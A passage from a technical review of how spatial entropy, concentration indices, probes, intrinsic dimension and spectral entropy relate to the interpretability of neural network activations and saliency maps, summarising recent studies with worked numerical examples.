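They then checked whether a unit's activation maps predict its interpretability score. They expected units with a clear local peak to be easier to understand, so they measured the average local contrast of each unit's maps, meaning how sharply nearby values differ. For each network, they compared contrast with interpretability using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. The correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.14. With about 84 units per network, unrelated quantities give a correlation beyond ±0.21 about one time in twenty, so even −0.24 is only weak evidence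 of a relationship.

Noise in the human scores probably did not hide a strong relationship. For a unit with a true score of 0.8, a score based on thirty answers has a standard error of about 0.07, while scores in a pilot study had a standard deviation of about 0.15 across units. An error of 0.07 would shrink a correlation by only about an eighth.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tried two measures of sparseness: the share of a unit's values that are zero after ReLU, and the share of images for which its entire map is zero. Neither was strongly related to interpretability.

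These measures are only loosely related to spatial entropy. A checkerboard and a large map of random noise both have high local contrast, but the checkerboard has an aura matrix entropy of zero and the noise has one near 1. The share of zeros is more closely related to position entropy because it limits how high that entropy can be. If 90% of a 14×14 map is zero, about 20 positions share the activation, and the position entropy is at most 4.3 bits out of a possible 7.6. But the share of zeros was averaged over all the images, including the many that hardly activate the unit, while the intuition is about the images that do activate it.

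Zimmermann and colleagues did not test entropy, but they published the human responses and the images, so someone else could compute the entropy of the same units' maps and compare it with the scores.

They also found that in most of the networks, a layer's depth did not predict how interpretable its units were. The clear exceptions were two networks trained on 400 million captioned images, where later layers were easier to interpret. Saliency maps have lower entropy in deeper layers, so if low entropy made units easier to understand, we would expect deeper layers to be easier to interpret in most networks.

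### Clicking on a feature and describing it

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, May 2026) reported a strong relationship between concentrated activation and human understanding. It also identified a flaw in the earlier task. The researchers repeated the task for two of the networks, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which give little information about what the unit detects. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently because they could rule out the image that looked more like the weakly activating examples. Zimmermann and colleagues had rated ResNet-50 as slightly more interpretable than the vision transformer (83% against 80%), but the order reverses when each score is compared with its own baseline.

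Colin and colleagues tested six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled images, and the other four are foundation models, trained on very large datasets for general use. They used a sparse autoencoder instead of testing single neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary.

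For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image that activates it, nine photographs that activate it strongly and a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps came from RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the response changes. Some participants clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. Others wrote a short description. About 13,400 responses from 377 people remained after quality checks.

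The click score is based on the heatmap value where the person clicked. Descriptions have two scores: plausibility, which is how well they match the feature's images according to CLIP, and agreement, which is how similar different people's descriptions are.

| Model | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
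| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

DINOv2 has the lowest click score and the lowest agreement, but people were most confident about its features. Confidence in understanding a feature is therefore poor evidence of understanding it.

To measure how concentrated a heatmap is, Colin and colleagues used the Hoyer index. For a heatmap x with n pixels, it is

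$$\frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The index is 0 for an even heatmap and 1 when a single pixel holds everything. If k pixels are equally bright and the rest are zero, the index is (√n − √k)/(√n − 1) and the position entropy is log₂ k. For heatmaps of this kind, a higher Hoyer index always means a lower position entropy, so this comes close to a test of position entropy.

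The table gives Spearman correlations across the six models, with those below the usual 5% significance threshold in bold:

| Property of the model | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration (Hoyer index) | **0.91** | **0.99** | **0.82** |
| Compressed size of heatmaps | −0.64 | −0.52 | **−0.88** |
| Match with human judgements of broad similarity (THINGS dataset) | **0.84** | **0.85** | **0.85** |
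| Match with human judgements of fine similarity (NIGHTS dataset) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Use of the same image regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |

Models with more concentrated features were easier to understand. So were models that group things as people do at a broad level, for example by treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass. Models that matched finer human judgements, such as how similar two butterflies are, were no easier to understand. A second dataset of broad judgements gave correlations of 0.6 to 0.7, which are not significant with six models.

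Six models is a very small sample, and Colin and colleagues calculated more than thirty correlations of this kind. After a strict correction for that number, only the correlation of 0.99 would remain significant. They also acknowledge that concentration and broad similarity may rise together across these models, which makes it hard to tell which one matters. And a correlation between the averages of six models doesn't show that the more concentrated features within one model are easier to understand, a question Zimmermann and colleagues tested for units.

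The scoring probably doesn't explain the result. The plausibility score uses small crops around the peak of each heatmap, which might favour concentrated features, but whole images give almost the same ranking. The click score puts concentrated features at a disadvantage. It assigns 0.5 to a click on a pixel of mean brightness. If the mean equals the median, random clicks score 0.5 on average, but if a few bright pixels raise the mean to the 80th percentile, random clicks average only 0.35.

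The two studies may disagree because their participants saw different things. Colin and colleagues showed people heatmaps of where each feature responds, so a concentrated heatmap showed them where to look. The workers in the earlier study saw only images, so a compact activation map couldn't guide them. Running the click task on convolutional units, with and without heatmaps, would test this explanation.

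Like position entropy, the Hoyer index ignores how pixels are arranged. The compressed size of the heatmaps partly reflects arrangement, because an image compresses to a smaller size when its pixels are predictable from their neighbours. This makes it the measure closest to aura matrix entropy. All three correlations have the expected sign, but only one is significant. A small compressed size does not imply concentration, since an evenly lit heatmap also compresses very well.

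Training a network to concentrate its activations spatially may make its maps easier to understand. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, has a click score almost nine points above DINOv2's, although the two models also differ in other ways. Zhang, Wu and Zhu used a spatial entropy term to train body-part filters in a convolutional network, but their evidence comes from labelled photographs, not from tests of human understanding.

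### Simple explanations and correct ones

A saliency map explains one decision, so it has to be correct as well as easy to read. Researchers often use entropy to judge how easy a map is to read. According to the survey *xAI-CV* (2025), Samek and colleagues measured the complexity of heatmaps this way. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) define an explanation's complexity as the position entropy of its attributions (the importance it gives each pixel or other input). They use natural logarithms, and take absolute values so that negative attributions count too. They prefer low complexity because people can't process much information at once. Other researchers use the Gini index, which is 0 when all attributions are equal and close to 1 when a single pixel has all the attribution. *Smaller is Better* (2025), on pruning vehicle vision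 systems, treats a higher Gini index as a sign that explanations are easier to understand, and *H-Sets* (2026) uses the index for the same purpose.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of such measures, defines complexity as the mental effort an explanation demands, but notes that the formulas in use essentially measure the explanation's size. Claims that a map is compact, understandable or faithful therefore need separate evidence. Compactness can be calculated from the map alone. Finding out whether people understand the map requires testing it with people, and finding out whether it is faithful, meaning that it marks what the network uses, requires changing the image or the network and observing the output.

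Suppose that a heatmap has 8×8 cells. In one photograph, the score for "dog" depends equally on the four cells that contain the dog. In another, the score for "forest" depends equally on all 64 cells, because there are trees everywhere. A faithful heatmap gives each dog cell a share of 1/4 and each forest cell a share of 1/64:

| | Dog | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with attribution | 4 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
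| Entropy | 2 bits | 6 bits |
| Gini index | 0.94 | 0 |

Both heatmaps are correct and easy to describe ("the dog" and "all the trees"), but the forest heatmap has three times the entropy. A heatmap that marked only four of the forest cells would have an entropy of 2 bits, but it would leave out 94% of what the network uses.

Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, illustrate this problem with an aerial image of a forest. Occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how far the score falls, produced a map that highlighted the forest evenly and had a Gini index of 0.08. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network, produced a map that highlighted a small area and had a Gini index of 0.47, although Klotz and colleagues consider it misleading. Maps of random noise averaged 0.19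 on the same dataset, so by this measure the evenly highlighted forest map was worse than noise. Their example uses the Gini index, but entropy also penalizes evenly spread maps.

The objection is sound, though a flat map isn't necessarily correct. Klotz and colleagues found that covering part of a field with a black patch raised one network's confidence in "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99. An occlusion map can therefore be flat even if the network relies on some patches more than others, because covering any single patch makes little difference.

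Faithfulness is also hard to measure in such images. Bhatt and colleagues measure it by hiding many random, equal-sized sets of pixels and correlating each set's total attribution with the resulting fall in the network's output. In the forest example, every set of eight cells has a total attribution of 1/8 and lowers the score by the same amount. Neither quantity varies, so the correlation is zero divided by zero even though the explanation is perfect. Klotz and colleagues warn of this instability in a closely related measure.

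Compact maps can also be incomplete. Klotz and colleagues cite a scene with five aeroplanes in which Grad-CAM highlighted only one. Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight for the whole image, so it can't weight channels differently for each object. Leaving out four aeroplanes lowers the position entropy and makes the heatmap easier to read, but less faithful if the network used all five.

Aura matrix entropy has the opposite bias to position entropy, and is lower for broad regions than for small objects. In a 55×55 map whose right half is fully lit, most neighbours are identical, and the aura matrix entropy is about 0.06. A map with a single lit 2×2 block in its interior scores 0.66, because the map varies so little that the block's edges account for much of its uncertainty. Position entropy reverses the ranking, with 2 bits for the block and more than 10 for the half-lit map. The claim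 that maps with low spatial entropy are easier to understand therefore favours different maps depending on the definition.

### Saliency maps from randomized networks

A saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the image. If a saliency method depends on what the network learned, its maps should change.

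Guided Backpropagation, which traces a score back to the pixels and keeps only positive signals, gave almost the same maps throughout. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues compare the maps to the output of an edge detector, which highlights the outlines in a photograph without using a trained model. The entropy of these maps would therefore depend mostly on the photograph.

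Grad-CAM passed, although not by every measure. On Inception v3, a convolutional network, its maps changed as the weights became random, but their structural similarity to the originals stayed about as high as it did for the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM produces a small heatmap and enlarges it, which makes the map smooth whatever the weights are.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. The Grad-CAM maps of these networks became "more disconnected", which would usually raise Peruzzo's entropy of connected patches. This is a small piece of evidence that networks produce more connected heatmaps when they learn real patterns, but Adebayo and colleagues judged the maps by eye and did not calculate their entropy.

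These checks have limits. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that maps of pure noise do extremely well on them, because noise never resembles the original map. They also showed that a correct map may hardly change when layers are randomized. When they randomized only the later layers of VGG16, LRP maps still gave little relevance to plain surfaces such as a lake or grass. The early layers, which kept their trained weights, barely responded to those surfaces and so passed little signal to the later layers. Results also depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed modified checks designed to control for the task.

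Even if a saliency method passes a weight-randomization test, the entropy of its maps may not depend on learning. If random weights move a bright spot from a dog's face to the opposite corner, the map changes completely but its position entropy stays the same. Entropy therefore needs a separate check, such as comparing trained and untrained networks. When Muşat and Andonie did this with AlexNet, its saliency maps had almost the same aura matrix entropy with random weights as with trained ones.

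As one of their measures, Klotz and colleagues calculate the histogram entropy of each saliency map before and after randomizing the whole network and record the relative increase. Grad-CAM scored 0.67, 0.49 and 0.46 on three datasets of aerial and satellite images, compared with 0.26, 0.36 and 0.17 for maps of random noise. Random noise doesn't depend on the network, so the relative increase in its entropy should be near zero. The published scores therefore seem to be on an adjusted scale, and only the comparison between Grad-CAM and noise is informative. It suggests that training lowers the histogram entropy of Grad-CAM maps in these ResNets. Klotz and colleagues used only the last convolutional layer, and in Muşat and Andonie's ResNet50, the last block was the only one where the trained network had lower entropy than the untrained one.

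## Do other measures agree about where information is concentrated?

Measures taken over many images do not show information concentrating steadily with depth. In deeper layers of trained convolutional networks, an image's class is easier to read from the layer's outputs, but the number of directions in which those outputs vary first grows and then shrinks. Spatial entropy, by contrast, mostly falls with depth because the maps get smaller at each downsampling step.

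### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier trained on the outputs of one layer while the network stays fixed. For each class, it multiplies every output by a weight and adds the results, then picks the class with the highest total. Its accuracy on new images measures how much class information a weighted sum can recover from that layer.

Probe accuracy can rise with depth even though a later layer cannot contain more information about the class than an earlier one. Suppose a unit outputs 0 for every dog and −1 or 1, equally often, for cats. The animal can always be determined from the output, but if cats and dogs are equally common, a probe with a single cut-off classifies at most 75% of the images correctly. If the next layer computes max(0, x) and max(0, −x), their sum is 1 for every cat and 0 for every dog, so a probe can classify every image correctly.

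Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, trained probes on ResNet152, using 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes. The probes' accuracy rose almost linearly with depth and peaked only after the last convolutional block, at layer 151. Probes that only separated animals from objects stopped improving at around layer 124, so the broad category becomes readable at an earlier layer than the exact class.

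Some of the rise may come from the architecture, which gives later probes more inputs. Doimo averaged each channel over all its positions before training the probe, which leaves 256 numbers per image at the end of the first block and 2,048 at the end of the last. Probing an untrained ResNet152 would show how much this matters, but his probe results cover only the trained one.

### Intrinsic dimension

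Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe how a set of points varies locally. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it. In a network layer, each image is a point, and each output is one of its coordinates. The layer may have hundreds of thousands of outputs (401,408 at layer 34 of ResNet152), but the images vary in far fewer ways.

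A common estimator, TwoNN, needs only the distances from each image to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂. For n images, the estimate is

$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{r_{2,i}}{r_{1,i}}\right]^{-1}$$

The method works because the volume around a point grows faster with distance in higher dimensions, so the second-nearest neighbour tends to be only slightly further away than the nearest. In d dimensions, the median ratio of the two distances is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for two dimensions and 1.007 for a hundred.

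In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues used this estimator on AlexNet, VGG networks and ResNets and found that intrinsic dimension rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones. Doimo extended the analysis from 3,500 images to 90,000. In ResNet152, the estimate peaked at layer 34, the end of the second of four blocks, and fell to about 20 at the output. In AlexNet and VGG19, it also peaked in the first third of the network.

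In an untrained ResNet152, by contrast, the estimate fell with depth, from 45 to 18. Training therefore produces the early rise, which appeared within the first 13 of 90 epochs. Most of the remaining training lowered the estimate in the later layers. Intrinsic dimension distinguishes trained from untrained networks much better than AlexNet's saliency-map entropy does.

Spatial entropy and intrinsic dimension show a similar pattern when each is compared with its untrained control. In ResNet50, training raised spatial entropy through most of the network but not in the last block. In ResNet152, training raised intrinsic dimension in the middle of the network, but at the end it stayed about as low as in the untrained network. This similarity may be a coincidence, since the networks and the quantities differ, but in both cases training seems to add variety before the network narrows down to an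 answer.

Low intrinsic dimension near the output goes with higher accuracy in some comparisons but not in others. Ansuini and colleagues found that networks with a lower dimension in their last hidden layer tended to be more accurate. Doimo compared classes within ResNet152 and found that their dimensions ranged from 13 to 29 but had hardly any relation to the network's accuracy on each class.

### From simple neighbours to classes

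Doimo also tracked which images lie close together in each layer. At layer 142 of ResNet152, only about 10% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours belonged to its own class. The share rose to 20% at layer 145, 50% at layer 148 and about 70% at layer 151. This rise is far more abrupt than that of probe accuracy, which is almost linear.

The difference arises because a probe can ignore most of a layer's variation, while distance includes all of it. If one direction separates cats from dogs and a hundred others vary just as much for unrelated reasons, a probe can put all its weight on the useful direction. But the nearest neighbour of a cat image may still be a dog image that happens to match it in the other hundred directions.

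To see how images group together, Doimo looked for regions where the points are unusually dense. The input had two main groups, roughly the light and the dark photographs, which had merged into one by layer 34. Two new groups, mostly animals and mostly objects, appeared by layer 97. These later split into smaller groups such as insects, birds and ships, then into single classes. This is good evidence that the network groups images by meaning, and nearly all grouping by exact class happens in the last few layers.

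At layer 34, where intrinsic dimension peaks, a few images, called hubs, are near neighbours of very many others. The most extreme hub was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. Many hubs are plain pictures, such as a dot or a blob on a nearly uniform background. To check this impression, Doimo calculated the histogram entropy of each photograph's pixel values and averaged it over the neighbours of every image. The average was lowest at layer 34.

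The low entropy here is in the input photographs, not in the activation maps. The layer as a whole varies in more ways than any other in the network. One possible explanation is that plain pictures activate few filters. If most images lie at a distance of 1 from the origin in unrelated directions, they are about 1.41 apart. An image that activates almost no filters lies near the origin, only about 1 from all of them, and so becomes the nearest neighbour of each.

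### Can a layer add dimensions?

In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove that the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise from layer to layer. Their proof applies to Lipschitz functions, which never increase the distance between two points by more than a fixed factor. Convolution, ReLU and pooling are all Lipschitz.

If two images are within a distance r of each other before the layer, they are within Lr afterwards. The ball of radius Lr around an image's output therefore contains at least as much probability as the ball of radius r around the image itself. Dimension describes how fast that probability shrinks as the radius approaches zero, and in that limit the constant L makes no difference, so the output cannot have a higher dimension than the input.

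The estimates rise anyway, even for photographs of a single class. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension, even as a consistent underestimate.

But the theorem concerns infinitely small distances, while the estimates depend on the actual gaps between images. For example, a ribbon 100 units long and 0.01 wide is two-dimensional, but 1,000 points scattered over it look one-dimensional because neighbours are about 0.1 apart, far more than the ribbon's width. If a layer stretches the width to 100, the points fill a square and look two-dimensional, although the true dimension hasn't changed.

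*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes the same effect. When one coordinate is much longer than the others, the measured dimension is too low, and a network that shortens that coordinate appears to add dimensions. In photographs, that coordinate may be overall brightness, since the split between light and dark images dominates the input of ResNet152 and is gone by layer 34. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data, the measured dimension of deep convolutional networks fell steadily with depth. Whether a convolutional network shows the rise and fall therefore depends on the data.

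The height of the peak is also uncertain. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) estimate dimension by comparing the distances and angles between neighbours with those in simulated data. In four pretrained convolutional networks, three estimators gave a similar rise and fall in dimension. But requiring both the average angle and the spread of the angles to match, rather than the spread alone, lowered the estimate at the peak by 100 to 214 dimensions.

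Differences in overall activation strength can cause errors of this kind. Huang and colleagues generated data with 70 dimensions and varied the strength of each sample. The estimated dimension was 22.8 with the stricter matching and 66.7 with the looser one. When they divided out the strengths, the stricter estimate rose to 71.9. The shape of an intrinsic-dimension curve is therefore more trustworthy than its values.

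### Spectral entropy and effective rank

Spectral entropy measures how evenly a layer's variation is shared among directions. The calculation starts from the covariance matrix of the layer's outputs over many images. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along perpendicular directions, and dividing each by their total gives shares that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}, \qquad H_{spec} = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

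Suppose a layer has two eigenvalues, 9 and 1. Their shares of the total are 0.9 and 0.1, so the spectral entropy is 0.47 bits. If both eigenvalues were 5, the entropy would be 1 bit, the maximum for two directions.

Effective rank turns the same idea into a number of directions. Its usual definition takes the square roots of the eigenvalues before calculating each one's share of the total. For eigenvalues of 9 and 1, the roots are 3 and 1, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy of the shares is 0.81 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives an effective rank of 1.75. Two equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 2.

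Schulte and Rügamer found that spectral entropy, which they call von Neumann entropy, closely resembles the estimated intrinsic dimension from layer to layer. Their main results come from three language models, but they saw the same resemblance in AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. They therefore suggest interpreting the rise and fall in estimated dimension as variance first spreading over more directions and then concentrating in fewer. A network can spread variance this way even though it can't increase the true dimension.

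This resemblance has been observed in trained networks, but intrinsic dimension and spectral entropy can differ. If the outputs for all images lie evenly around a circle, one coordinate is enough to describe them locally, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. The circle's variance is split equally between two directions, so its spectral entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a filled disc, which has an intrinsic dimension of 2.

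The number of images limits spectral entropy, as it does other entropies over a sample. With 500 images, spectral entropy cannot exceed 8.96 bits, however wide the layer is.

### Compact maps, more directions

A layer's maps can become more compact while its spectral entropy rises. For example, suppose a unit produces a 2×2 map. The background has a brightness of 1 or 9, equally often, and an object adds 1 at one position chosen at random. The next layer subtracts each map's average and applies ReLU, which leaves 0.75 at the object's position and zeros elsewhere.

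| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a map | 9, 9, 9, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0.75 |
| Average position entropy | 1.96 bits | 0 bits |
| Eigenvalues over all images | 64, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.14, 0.14, 0.14, 0 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.11 bits | 1.58 bits |

Before the subtraction, almost all the variation between images is in overall brightness, which is a single direction. Removing it leaves three equal directions that describe where the object is. Information is now as concentrated as it can be within each map, even though the layer's variation is spread more evenly across directions than before.

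The measures miss different things:

| Measure | Profile in trained convolutional networks | Blind to |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial entropy of single maps | falls, mainly at downsampling | how a unit's output differs between images |
| Linear probe accuracy | rises | class information that a weighted sum cannot recover, and whether the network uses what the probe finds |
| Estimated intrinsic dimension | usually rises, then falls | what the dimensions represent, and variation much finer than the gaps between images |
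| Spectral entropy and effective rank | similar to estimated intrinsic dimension | what the directions represent, and whether the points lie on a curve or fill the space |

Neither intrinsic dimension nor spectral entropy uses labels, so a fall in either can come from dropping irrelevant detail or from losing information about the class. The same is true of a fall in entropy over inputs.

### Spectral entropy in language models and small tasks

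The most direct test of whether spectral entropy predicts probe accuracy used language models, not convolutional networks. In *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of five language models for six text-classification benchmarks, such as recognising positive film reviews. For each of the 30 pairs of model and benchmark, they correlated the probe's AUC with the layer's spectral entropy and effective rank across layers.

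The average correlations with AUC were −0.464 for spectral entropy and −0.451 for effective rank. These negative correlations are consistent with concentrated layers being easier to read, but they could also arise because both AUC and the spectral measures change with depth. After Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues removed the smooth trend with depth, the averages were close to zero, at 0.076 and −0.046.

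Spectral entropy and effective rank were also poor guides to choosing a layer. Picking the layer with the highest spectral entropy gave an AUC 5.7 percentage points lower than using the model's middle layer, and picking the one with the highest effective rank gave an AUC 6.2 points lower. Given the negative correlations, the layer with the lowest value might have been a better choice. The spectral measures were computed on a separate collection of 200 sentences per concept, not on the benchmark texts, which may have weakened the correlations.

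Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, make a stronger claim for spectral entropy, based on very small tasks. They studied "grokking", in which a network memorizes its training examples early but succeeds on new ones only much later. They trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 97, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 97. They divided spectral entropy by its maximum, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

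In all ten runs, this entropy began to drop sharply before the network generalized, on average 1,020 steps earlier. The network generalized at around step 14,360, when the entropy had fallen to a threshold of about 0.61. For another task, combining permutations of five objects, the threshold was about 0.66.

Truong and colleagues tested whether the fall matters by blending each example's representation with another's during training, in proportions of 90% and 10%. This delayed generalization by 5,020 steps on average, though all ten runs still generalized. In a second version, they also kept the overall size of the network's weights on its normal course. The delay grew to 8,304 steps among the 28 of 30 runs that generalized, so the size of the weights does not explain the delay.

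It is less clear that entropy does. If the two blended examples are unrelated, blending multiplies the variance in every direction by the same factor, 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so each direction's share of the variance, and therefore the spectral entropy, stays the same. Blending can then keep entropy high only by changing what the network learns, and it also adds noise that could slow learning by itself. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that side effects on training could contribute to the delay.

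They also found a network in which entropy collapsed without any generalization. In a fully connected network trained on a smaller version of the addition task, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, well below the transformers' threshold, but accuracy on new examples stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. The remaining directions in this network hardly matched the periodic patterns that solve modular addition, whereas those in the transformers matched them increasingly well.
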